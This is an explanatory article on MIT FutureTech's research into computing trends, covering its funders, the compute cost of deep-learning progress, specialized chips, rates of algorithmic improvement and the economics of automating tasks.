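# MIT FutureTech's research on computing trends, algorithmic progress and the economics of automation

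## What does MIT FutureTech study, and which ideas does its work rest on?

MIT FutureTech is a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that studies what drives progress in computing and artificial intelligence (AI), and how that progress affects the economy. Neil Thompson founded the group in 2019 and directs it. It is part of both the university's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL) and the Initiative on the Digital Economy at MIT Sloan, the university's business school. According to the initiative's page *Neil Thompson*, more than 110 researchers work in the group, which makes it one of the largest research groups at MIT.

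Thompson has a doctorate in business and public policy and master's degrees in computer science, statistics and economics. The staff are also a mix of computer scientists, engineers and economists. The group grew out of Thompson's work on Moore's law, Gordon Moore's 1965 prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling every year or two. Chipmakers are now close to the physical and economic limits of shrinking transistors. This matters beyond the chip industry because machine learning, weather forecasting, oil exploration and protein folding have all relied on cheaper computing, according to MIT CSAIL's *Thompson receives grant, launches FutureTech Research Project*.

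The group has since moved on to studying language models and jobs, and lately science. MIT Sloan's page *Neil Thompson* describes a recent survey in which about 44% of scientists reported that their main bottleneck had shifted toward later stages of research, such as physical experiments. FutureTech also houses the AI Risk Repository, a public database in which the MIT AI Risk Initiative has collected more than 1,600 risks from over 65 frameworks and papers.

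### Who pays for the research

Most of FutureTech's money seems to have come from Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The grantmaker advises Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy first recommended $550,688 for Thompson's research in 2020. A $13.3 million grant followed in March 2022, according to Good Ventures' *AI Trends and Impacts Research (2022)*. CSAIL announced that grant as the launch of the FutureTech project, so the group founded in 2019 was presumably smaller. Good Ventures' 2023 grant record lists another $2.9 million, and Open Philanthropy (2025) lists a further $3.6 million. The four grants total about $20.3 million, which is up to four-fifths of the more than $25 million in funding reported on Thompson's profile.

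All four grants fall under the funder's program on potential risks from advanced AI. An organization that worries about powerful AI has some stake, though not a commercial one, in whether AI progress looks fast. This does not appear to have pushed the results toward faster progress. With Open Philanthropy's funding, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) concluded in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that one important kind of progress had been far slower for small-scale users of computing than researchers had assumed.

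MIT FutureTech's *About* page lists IBM and Accenture among the funders, and a FutureTech job advertisement adds Microsoft. These firms sell AI, the computing it runs on, or advice about it, and they gain when customers believe that automation pays. IBM has the closest tie to the group. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab paid for the group's best-known study of automation costs, Fortune (2024) reported, and two of the seven people who wrote a 2026 follow-up work at IBM. The first study's main result, that only 23% of the wages exposed to computer vision would be worth automating, does little to promote AI. Its other finding, that AI sold as a subscription service could make more tasks worth automating, is more favorable to a company like IBM.

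*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy and an unnamed "technology company" funded the paper, which contains grades for the work of 41 language models. A reader cannot tell whether that company built any of the models.

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a nonprofit grantmaker, gave $1.6 million to a joint project of FutureTech and Carnegie Mellon University's Block Center on how AI affects workers. It gave another $300,000 to FutureTech's Ana Trišović to map how scientists use AI (Sloan Foundation, 2025). FutureTech's public funders include the National Science Foundation.

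FutureTech is also only partly independent of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) was a joint paper. Seven of its nine authors gave Epoch as an affiliation and three gave FutureTech, with Tamay Besiroglu listed at both. Besiroglu and his co-author Carl Guo now appear among the alumni on MIT FutureTech's *Team* page. Agreement between a FutureTech paper and an Epoch paper is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated groups would be. They don't always agree, though. The estimate in this joint paper is the main one that Gundlach and colleagues challenge, and Thompson is an author of both papers.

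### From computing to jobs

The group's papers range from chip design to wages, but one line of reasoning connects most of them. The amount of computing developers use and the quality of their algorithms determine what an AI system can do. The cost of reaching a given level of performance determines whether firms use the system, and the tasks they automate determine what happens to the workers who used to do them.

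*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, 2024), a study funded by the MIT-IBM lab, uses the example of bakers checking their ingredients for spoilage. A bakery could in theory install a camera and train a computer vision system to do this. Computing, data and algorithms determine whether the system can be accurate enough, but the decision to buy it is financial. If the bakery buys it, the bakers still have to knead dough and watch ovens, but they divide their time differently. The effect on their pay depends on which tasks the machine takes over. According to work by Thompson and the economist David Autor, removing the less expert part of a job tends to raise wages and reduce employment, while removing the expert part tends to lower wages and increase employment.

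The evidence for these steps is uneven. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) connect performance to cost and cost to labor in a single model, but they fit it to computer vision. They argue by analogy that language models have similar economics, which is plausible because both kinds of system improve with diminishing returns. For language models, the group has instead asked experienced workers to grade the output, which shows what the models can do but not what it would cost a firm to use them.

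### Measuring computing and error

The unit of account in the technical papers is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Multiplying 3.1 by 2.4 takes one FLOP, and adding 5 to the result takes another. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs that a developer uses to train a model. For language models, Ho and colleagues use a standard approximation:

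C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in per token: a multiplication and an addition when the model makes its prediction, and roughly four more when the training procedure works out how to correct the model. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. A chip that performed 10¹⁵ operations a second continuously would finish in 33 hours. Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, which would take the same chip 150 days.

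Loss measures a model's prediction error, and lower is better. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. If the text "the cat sat on the" is followed by "mat", a model that gave "mat" a probability of one-half has a loss of 0.69 on that word, and a model that gave it one-tenth has a loss of 2.3. Researchers average the loss over a large body of text.

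A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as models, data or compute grow. Ho and colleagues start from one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss. E is the part that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the error from having a finite model, and the third is the error from having a finite amount of text. A and B are constants, and the scaling exponents α and β set how quickly each error shrinks. When a developer splits the budget well between a larger model and more text, the removable part of the loss also falls as a power of total training compute, with its own exponent.

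Small differences in that exponent can greatly change long-range projections. Gundlach and colleagues measured a value of 0.093 for Transformers, the leading language-model design since 2017. At that value, ten times the compute cuts the removable loss by about 19%, and halving it takes about 1,700 times the compute. With the exponent of 0.154 that Hoffmann and colleagues found, halving the removable loss would take only about 90 times the compute. The two teams used different data and split text into tokens differently, so the gap between their exponents does not mean that one had a better method.

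### Better chips and better methods

Developers can get more out of a training budget through hardware progress, which gives them more FLOPs for the same money, and through algorithmic progress, which lets them reach the same performance with fewer FLOPs. Ho and colleagues define one algorithm as twice as good as another if it achieves the same result with half the compute. If a training run needs 10²⁰ FLOPs and costs $1,000, a chip that halves the price of computing lowers the cost to $500, and the run still takes 10²⁰ FLOPs. An algorithm that is twice as good also lowers the cost to $500, because the run then takes only 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. With both, the developer pays $250.

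The group calls the saving from a better method its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the older method would need to match the newer one. In the example, the gain is 2. It is disputed whether one number is enough, since a method might save little compute in a small training run and a great deal in a large one.

Rising budgets are a third factor. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Some of that growth comes from better chips and some from developers spending more, and none of it counts as algorithmic progress.

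The definition is also narrower than it sounds. Ho and colleagues measure only pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. They leave out later improvements such as better fine-tuning or prompting a model to write out its intermediate steps. Gundlach and colleagues stop at innovations from 2023 and exclude later reasoning models, although they cite an estimate that the move to such models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The AI systems of 2026 rely heavily on these later methods, so the pre-training figures probably miss a good deal of the progress behind them.

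### Jobs as bundles of tasks

For the other half of its work, the group borrows the idea from labor economics that a job is a bundle of tasks, which machines take over one at a time. The standard list of tasks is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. Li and colleagues count 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks in it, an average of about 18.5 per occupation. The researchers pick out the tasks that a given technology might handle. Li and colleagues found 420 for computer vision, while Mertens and colleagues tested language models on more than 6,000 tasks that are at least partly text-based.

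In addition to the list, the researchers need to know how accurate the work has to be before they can estimate the cost of automating a task. Li and colleagues used a survey of 3,778 experts in the relevant fields for this. Mertens and colleagues similarly asked their evaluators how long each piece of work would take a person.

Earlier research mostly measured exposure, the share of tasks that AI could technically perform or assist, whatever the cost. FutureTech's economists focus more on cost-effective automation, which costs a firm less than the labor it replaces. If a worker who earns $50,000 a year divided the time evenly among 18.5 tasks, the average number in a job, each task would cost the employer about $2,700 a year. Automating one task could save a bakery with five such workers at most about $13,500 a year, and the owner would have to use those savings to pay for a camera and for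 developing and maintaining the system. Bakers at a chain with a thousand bakeries of the same size would be equally exposed to AI, but the chain would have a far better reason to automate because it could develop the system once and save up to $13.5 million a year.

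## Why does each improvement in deep learning need so much more computing?

Deep learning, the method behind modern image recognition, translation and language models, uses neural networks, which are programs with many layers of parameters. From 2012 to 2019, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues argued in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) that this could not last. They gave a theoretical reason why better models need disproportionately more compute, measured the effect in published research, and projected the cost of further progress. They were right about diminishing returns but underestimated how long developers would keep paying for more compute. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

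### Why flexible models are expensive

The theory starts from a trade-off between expertise and computing. Suppose 10 measurements out of 1,000 determine an outcome. An expert who knows which 10 matter can build a small model that learns quickly. A developer without that knowledge has to include all 1,000 and learn from the data which are useful. When Thompson and colleagues simulated this case, the large model needed 1,500 observations to become as accurate as the small one was with 15. Penalizing the large model for using variables that contributed little cut this to 175 observations, but did much less to reduce the computing. The large model can still be worth the extra data and computing, because experts often miss something, and a model that lacks an important variable stops improving however much data it gets.

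Neural networks take this flexibility to an extreme. Noisy Student, the leading image classifier when the paper came out, had 480 million parameters and 1.2 million labeled training images, or 400 parameters per image. The authors then ask what it would take to divide such a model's error by some number k:

1. Prediction error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, much as a pollster has to question four times as many people to halve the margin of error. Dividing the error by k therefore takes at least k² times the data.
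2. These networks work well when they have more parameters than examples, so the number of parameters has to grow with the data. The model also becomes k² times larger.
3. Training compute depends on the product of the two, as in the formula C ≈ 6ND, so it grows by k² × k², or k⁴.

Halving the error takes at least 16 times as much compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes at least 10,000 times as much. The authors call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate.

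The second step, that a model needs more parameters than training examples, fits language models badly. The model in the previous section had 20 tokens of text for every parameter. The arithmetic still works if developers increase data and parameters in proportion, which is roughly what Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022, but the reason for doing so must be different.

### What the published models showed

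*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* examined 1,058 research papers on five tasks, including image classification, translation and answering questions about a text, to see how computing and error were related in practice. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues expanded this to 1,527 papers in their 2022 revision. They measured error with benchmarks, which are standard tests with right and wrong answers. The most important was ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs on which a system's error rate is the share of pictures it labels wrongly.

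Researchers reported their computing poorly. The 1,527 papers yielded 785 models, but the authors could count the arithmetic operations for only 91 of them. For 114, they could make a rougher estimate, which they call hardware burden, by multiplying the number of processors by their speed and the training time.

They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

log(1/error) = a + b × log(compute)

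The slope b measures how much the error rate falls as compute grows. Dividing the error rate by k takes k^(1/b) times as much compute. The 2022 estimate of b for ImageNet is 0.082, so ten times the compute lowers the error rate by about 17%, and the power 1/b is about 12. The 2020 version had a slope of 0.11 and a power of 9.

The gap between these powers and the theoretical 4 is enormous in money. Suppose a model costs $1,000 to train and mislabels 20% of pictures, and the price of computing stays the same:

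| Power | Compute needed to halve the error | Cost of reaching 10% error | Cost of reaching 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (theoretical minimum) | 16 times | $16,000 | $256,000 |
| 9 (2020 estimate) | 512 times | $512,000 | $262 million |
| 12.1 (2022 estimate) | about 4,400 times | $4.4 million | $19 billion |

A real case falls between the two estimates. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, trained on two graphics chips for five or six days. By 2018, NASNet-A had half AlexNet's error rate but had used more than 1,000 times as much computing, according to *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021), an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. Better hardware accounted for only a sixfold increase. The rest came from using more processors or running them for longer, which costs proportionally more.

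The fitted powers are uncertain. The 95% range for the 2020 estimate ran from 7 to 13.9, and for the 2022 estimate from 10.6 to 14.1. The fitted line also combines the effects of more compute and better methods, because researchers were finding better methods in the same years that they were using more compute. Adding a time trend to stand in for better methods raised the power to 15.5, with three years of improvement equivalent to about ten times the compute. At that power, halving the error with methods held fixed would take roughly 46,000 times the compute. The data for other tasks are thin. The estimate for object detection, in which a system locates the objects in a picture, fell from about 50 in the first version to 16 in the second. The estimate for picking out names in text was 37, but it is very imprecise, since it came from only 12 models and had a range of 20 to 200.

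Researchers derive scaling laws like the one in the previous section differently, by training one type of model at several sizes and measuring how the error falls. In these experiments, which Epoch AI has reviewed, the curve has the same shape that Thompson and colleagues found, though some show much faster gains. For the NASNet family, the power was only 5.3.

The 2022 version has a good reply to this, which is that a family of models can appear to benefit greatly from compute just because its small versions are bad. If NASNets kept improving at that rate, one with the compute of the largest vision models would have an error rate of 6.85%, more than two percentage points lower than that of any existing system, but nobody had built one. EfficientNets, which were close to the best available at most sizes, had a power of 12.3, almost the same as that of the field as a whole.

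Language models show a similar pattern. The exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues found corresponds to a power of about 6.5, and the one that Gundlach and colleagues found corresponds to about 10.8. Both powers are well above 4, although they apply to removable loss, which isn't the same as an error rate.

### Diminishing returns outside deep learning

Other kinds of computing show the same pattern, or a harsher one. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing in five fields. In each one, multiplying the computing by ten added a roughly fixed amount to performance:

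| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Share of variation explained by computing | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Predicting how proteins fold | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Offshore oil exploration at BP | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

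A chess player rated 242 points above an opponent should score about 80% in games between them. A program can raise its rating by looking further ahead, but the number of positions multiplies with every move. With ten options per turn, looking four turns ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the length of the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times the computing. The US weather agency increased its computing almost a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. The error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

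The shares in the table probably overstate the contribution of computing alone. Thompson and colleagues cite a study showing that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov, several years before IBM's Deep Blue did so with massively more computing. Better algorithms must therefore have contributed a great deal, yet the regression attributes only 12% to everything except computing. This is probably because faster machines and better programs arrived together, and the regression attributes the gains from both to computing. They acknowledge that their figures include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra computing.

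The researchers have stronger evidence that computing helps than evidence of how much it helps, especially for proteins and oil. Engineers test whether it helps directly, for example by letting a weather model run for twice its usual time to see whether the forecast improves. The protein result rests on only five models, because almost none of about 200 papers reported how much computing they used. The researchers had also planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because their data were missing or implausible. A gain of 43 percentage points in the success rate also can't be repeated many times, since the rate can't exceed 100%.

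### The projected bill

Thompson and colleagues extended their ImageNet trend line below the best error rate of 2020, which was 11.5% at a training cost of about $1 million. They projected that reaching 5% would take 10²⁸ FLOPs and cost $100 billion. Generating the electricity would release about 10 billion pounds of carbon dioxide, as much as New York City emits in a month. Reaching 1% would cost $10²⁰, roughly a million times the world's annual economic output.

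The authors did not expect anyone to pay this. They gave the figures to show how much more efficient deep learning would have to become. In the magazine article they wrote that researchers must adapt their methods "or face a future of much slower progress." They thought they already saw the first signs of this slowdown. OpenAI had left a known mistake in its language model GPT-3 because training had cost more than $4 million and retraining was not feasible. A large European supermarket chain had abandoned a system that was markedly better at predicting which products would sell, because its executives thought the system cost too much to train and run.

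The article presents the $100 billion projection together with the ninth power, but the projection does not follow from it. Cutting the error from 11.5% to 5% divides it by 2.3, and 2.3 to the ninth power is about 1,800, which would raise the cost of a $1 million model to about $2 billion. The projected increase was 100,000-fold, which matches a power of about 14. That number came from the other regression, on hardware burden. The choice between two reasonable measures of compute therefore changed the projected cost by a factor of more than 50.

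The choice of curve affected the cost estimate even more. An exponential curve, in which each equal reduction in error multiplies the compute needed by the same factor, fitted the data about as well. With that curve, the estimated cost of reaching a 5% error rate was $10¹⁹.

Two years later, in the 2022 version, Thompson and colleagues lowered their main projection by a factor of 100, estimating that a 5% error rate would need 10²⁶ FLOPs, $1 billion and 100 million pounds of carbon dioxide. By then the best error rate had fallen to 9.0%, and the estimated exponent in the hardware regression was 10.8 instead of 14. Manso repeated the warning at a 2024 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Gill (2024), in *CCC @ AAAS*, reports that he compared the emissions from reaching a 3% error rate to a month of New York City's emissions. In 2021 the same comparison had been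 made for a 5% error rate.

### What happened next

ImageNet is now a poor test of the forecast. Some of its labels are wrong or ambiguous, so an error rate near 5% would partly reflect the labels. The biggest spenders have also moved on to general-purpose language models. The forecast's predictions about compute and money are easier to check.

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, five times the amount that Thompson and colleagues described as prohibitive in 2022, and cost $490 million. Thompson and colleagues had projected about twice that cost for a run one-fifth the size. Training Grok 4 cost about 120 times as much as training GPT-3, which OpenAI could not afford to train twice.

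The carbon projection was closer. Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's emissions at 150,000 tons, or about 330 million pounds. Stanford's estimate is 72,816 tons, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate*. Both estimates are higher than the 2022 projection for a 5% error rate, and Grok 4's run was five times as large as the projected one. Both are also at most about 3% of the authors' estimate of New York City's monthly emissions.

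The original threshold of 10²⁸ FLOPs is still about 20 times larger than Grok 4's training run. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, a run of 10²⁸ FLOPs would come about two years after Grok 4 and cost around $5 billion. Each dollar buys roughly 1.4 times as much compute as a year earlier, so most of the growth in compute still comes from higher spending, as it did between AlexNet and NASNet-A.

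The returns on compute have diminished about as the researchers described. Using 10,000 times the compute would cut the ImageNet error rate by slightly more than half, according to their 2022 estimate. The same increase would cut the removable loss of Transformers by about 58%, based on the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

Developers paid for the improvements anyway. The paper does little to explain why, because it estimates what each improvement would cost but not what it would be worth. A modest fall in loss can make a language model useful for work it could not do before, and customers pay for that work. The value of further improvement also mattered in chess, where the cost of the leading systems peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and then fell as developers came to prefer cheaper machines.

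General-purpose models also changed who bears the cost. The supermarket chain had to justify its system with its own sales forecasts, whereas a language model's developer can spread the cost of one training run over millions of users. In the magazine article, Thompson and colleagues had considered a similar approach called meta-learning, which means training one system on varied data and using it for many purposes. They judged that it was far from fulfilling its promise, because image classifiers did much worse on pictures that differed even slightly from their training data. That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2021, but it was probably their most consequential mistake as forecasters.

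In their defense, they warned that progress would slow only if methods didn't become more efficient, and methods did (later sections discuss by how much). Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for other models. But they also wrote that computing costs would "soon be constraining" for a range of applications, which has not happened for the leading developers in the six years since.

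Growth in training compute could still slow, more because of limits on time and supply than because of unwillingness to pay. Developers have been lengthening their training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which has contributed around a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects the longest to reach that limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to keep the same pace.

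The supply of AI chips is also growing more slowly than training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is rising 2.5-fold a year, half the rate for training compute, so the share of new chips that a leading training run needs doubles every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including for research and services to users, so the share can double a few more times. Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030. But eventually training compute can grow only as fast as manufacturers produce chips and engineers get more out of each one.

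## Where can faster computing come from as chips improve more slowly?

Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, is nearing its end. Shrinking the transistors also used to make them switch faster, but that gain stopped around 2005. General-purpose processors improved by 48% a year at their fastest rate, which would make a chip 50 times faster in a decade. From 2008 to 2013 they improved by about 8% a year, which would only double a chip's speed in a decade.

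The slowdown matters because users used to get faster computing just by buying a new computer. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) proposed three replacements: better software, better algorithms and better hardware design. They expected the gains to be substantial but "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". Thompson sounded more pessimistic in SciTechDaily's *Q&A*, where he said that in many applications other kinds of innovation could not make up for the loss of Moore's law.

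### Faster software

To show how much speed programmers leave unused, the 2020 paper takes the example of multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) with 4,096 rows and columns each. The standard method needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions for each of the 16.8 million entries in the answer, or about 137 billion FLOPs in all. Schardl (2023), one of the paper's authors, gave these timings for the same problem in an MIT course:

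| Version of the program | Seconds | Speed compared with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 18 |
| C with loops reordered | 178 | 118 |
| Compiler set to optimize | 55 | 385 |
| Loops run in parallel | 3.04 | 6,921 |
| Matrices split into blocks, in parallel | 1.30 | 16,197 |
| Compiler uses vector instructions | 0.70 | 30,272 |
| Programmer chooses vector instructions | 0.39 | 53,292 |

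The arithmetic is the same in every row. Python works out what each instruction means while the program runs, whereas a C compiler translates the program beforehand. Reordering the loops lets the processor read numbers in the order they are stored in memory. The parallel versions use all the processor's cores instead of one, and splitting the matrices into blocks keeps the numbers in the fast memory near those cores. Vector instructions apply one operation to several numbers at once.

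Hardware improving at 48% a year would have needed 28 years to deliver the same speedup, and at 8% a year it would need about 140. But a programmer can get this gain only once. The last version already runs at about 42% of the processor's peak speed, so even perfect software could make it at most 2.4 times faster. Most people who multiply large matrices, certainly including AI developers, already use libraries that specialists have tuned. The remaining potential for speedups is mostly in ordinary programs, where a programmer's time has usually cost more than the computer's.

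### Specialized chips

A general-purpose processor has to do every kind of calculation reasonably well, while a graphics processor (GPU) handles fewer kinds. The GPU runs at about a third of the clock speed but does roughly 100 times as many calculations per clock cycle. This suits work that splits into many similar pieces, rarely has to fetch data from memory and tolerates low precision. GPUs are therefore well suited to deep learning but poorly suited to databases.

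FutureTech used figures up to 2019 to analyze who would switch to specialized chips. Producing a specialized chip with the newest technology cost about $80 million in 2018, and the maker has to recover that from the copies it sells. The chip also competes with later general-purpose chips. If those improve by 48% a year, they take less than two years to catch up with a specialized chip that starts out twice as fast. At 8% a year, they take nine years. The researchers estimated that the slowdown cut the number of copies needed to justify such a chip from about 1 million to 81,000. For a chip 100 times as fast, the number fell from 83,000 to 15,000.

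When customers switch to specialized processors, their money no longer funds improvements in general-purpose chips. In the past, better general-purpose chips attracted more buyers, whose purchases financed the next generation. Meanwhile, the cost of a leading factory has risen 11% a year, to roughly $7 billion in 2017. With fewer buyers, general-purpose chips improve more slowly, which gives the remaining customers less reason to upgrade. MIT FutureTech describes the result as a "fast lane" for applications with specialized processors and a slow one for the rest. Scientists who run rare calculations are likely to end up in the slow lane, because they buy too few chips to interest a manufacturer.

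The AI chip market of 2025 and 2026 has borne out the prediction of a fast lane. The supply of AI computing power is growing fast, although much of that growth comes from selling more chips. Manufacturers have also tailored the chips closely to AI. NVIDIA's B300, for example, has circuits for four-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values. It is far slower at double-precision arithmetic, which has about 16 significant digits and is needed for many scientific simulations.

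Some double-precision calculations can nevertheless be done on a chip's faster four-bit circuits. Researchers at ETH Zurich replaced one large double-precision matrix multiplication with dozens of four-bit ones and got the result up to 83 times faster than with the chip's own double-precision routine, according to GeekRadar's *How four-bit math beat native double precision by up to 83×* (2026). Their method represents a long number by its remainders after division by several small numbers. For example, dividing 23 by 3, 5 and 7 leaves 2, 3 and 2, and no other whole number from 0 to 104 leaves the same three remainders, so a computer can work with the small numbers and reconstruct the large one at the end. If "dozens" means at least 24, the four-bit circuits must have done at least about 2,000 times as many multiplications per second as the double-precision routine in the best case.

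NVIDIA (2026) has released new double-precision algorithms for simulations that spend most of their time multiplying matrices. So fewer users are probably left with slowly improving chips than the researchers feared, at least among those who can express their problem as matrix multiplication. AI chips still serve databases poorly, but their specialized arithmetic supports many other uses, since one language model can translate, write code and answer questions.

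### How fast algorithms improve

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that in many areas better algorithms had sped up computing far more than faster processors had, but the council relied on a single example. A 2013 review by Katja Grace, summarized in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), covered several fields and estimated that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. Grace thought this estimate was optimistic, because people notice the problems where progress is fast.

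In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) drew their sample from 57 textbooks. They found 113 problems that at least one of the textbooks treated as important, and traced the family of algorithms for each problem through more than 1,137 research papers. They counted an algorithm as an improvement if the number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the input than in earlier algorithms.

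One family finds the stretch of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum, a calculation geneticists use. The first method, from 1977, took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982 there was one that took about n. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillion times fewer steps. Sherry and Thompson convert such gains into a yearly rate:

yearly rate = (old steps / new steps)^(1/t) − 1

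Here t is the number of years. Over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, a trillionfold gain works out to 93% a year. For a list of 1,000 numbers, the same discovery gives a millionfold gain, or 39% a year, and for a billion numbers the rate is 168%. The rate is higher for larger problems because n³ grows faster than n.

The formula also makes progress look smoother than it was. All of this improvement came within five years, and anyone who adopted the 1982 method has gained nothing from better algorithms since, while hardware kept getting faster.

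For 110 families, Sherry and Thompson compared these rates with the average improvement in processors from 1978 to 2017:

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Their main result is that 30% to 43% of algorithm families improved at least as much as hardware on "moderate-sized problems." (MIT FutureTech's website gives the upper figure as 45%.) Problems with a billion items count as moderate here, which is a generous definition. For problems with a thousand items, new chips usually brought larger gains than new algorithms.

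Algorithm families varied widely around these averages. Nearly half hardly improved, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The fast-improving families typically began with an exponential-time algorithm, in which each additional item multiplied the number of steps. A later algorithm avoided this, which reduced the time needed to solve the problem more than any plausible improvement in chips could.

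Discoveries of better algorithms have become rarer since the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families then known. One reason is that around half of the problems already have algorithms whose growth rate nobody can improve, according to work cited in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026).

### Settling for a nearly correct answer

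Sherry and Thompson considered only exact algorithms, but for some problems, accepting a small error saves far more time than any exact method could. The traveling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest route through a set of stops. Solving it exactly for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one.

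Li, Lynch and colleagues checked how common such cases are in a set of 118 problems similar to the earlier set. Only about 20% have benefited significantly from approximation. But with approximation, at least a quarter of the problems that would otherwise take exponential or similar time become manageable, and the share solvable in time proportional to the input size rises from 35% to 43%. When the researchers converted the savings into yearly rates, 85% to 90% of problems showed no noticeable speedup, whatever the problem size and allowed error.

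They take this as a reason for skepticism about AI. A neural network of a given size performs a fixed number of calculations per step, so there are many functions it can only approximate. If few textbook problems have approximate algorithms with guaranteed accuracy, many of the approximations that networks learn will probably lack guarantees too.

That seems right about guarantees, but we can infer less from it about usefulness. The researchers found no approximate algorithms for 60 of the 118 problems, sometimes because the answer is yes or no and can't be nearly right, and sometimes because nobody had taken much interest. A method without a worst-case guarantee may also work well on the cases people care about. And an AI system doesn't have to approximate the answer itself if it can find or write an exact algorithm, as OpenAI's models did for matrix multiplication in the fall of 2026.

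### The new exponent for matrix multiplication

The standard method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the power to about 2.371. The lowest power that any method can approach is called the exponent of matrix multiplication, and many researchers expected it to be 2. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that methods can approach a power of 9/4, or 2.25. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) re-proved this in a more general form. On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

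On paper the savings over the standard method are large:

| Rows and columns (n) | n³ | n^2.25 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | 32,000 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 5.6 million | 178 |
| 4,096 | 69 billion | 134 million | 512 |
| 1 million | 10¹⁸ | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 32,000 |

These gains are modest as yearly rates. Sherry and Thompson measure a matrix by its number of entries and count improvement on old problems from 1940. A matrix with a million entries has 1,000 rows, so the gain is 178-fold over 86 years, or 6.2% a year. With a billion entries, it is 9.5% a year. Both rates are well below the medians for all algorithm families in their study. Most of the gain is also old, since lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 saves only a factor of 2.3 at 1,000 rows.

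Even that factor may never be achieved on a real computer, because the exponent leaves out constants. If the new method took a million times n^2.25 steps, it would beat the standard one only for matrices with more than 100 million rows, and storing one such matrix in double precision would take 80 million gigabytes. The million is hypothetical, but there is reason to expect a large constant. The method in the proof by Amanov and colleagues combines more and more copies of a small construction, and the wasted work becomes negligible only as the number of copies grows without limit.

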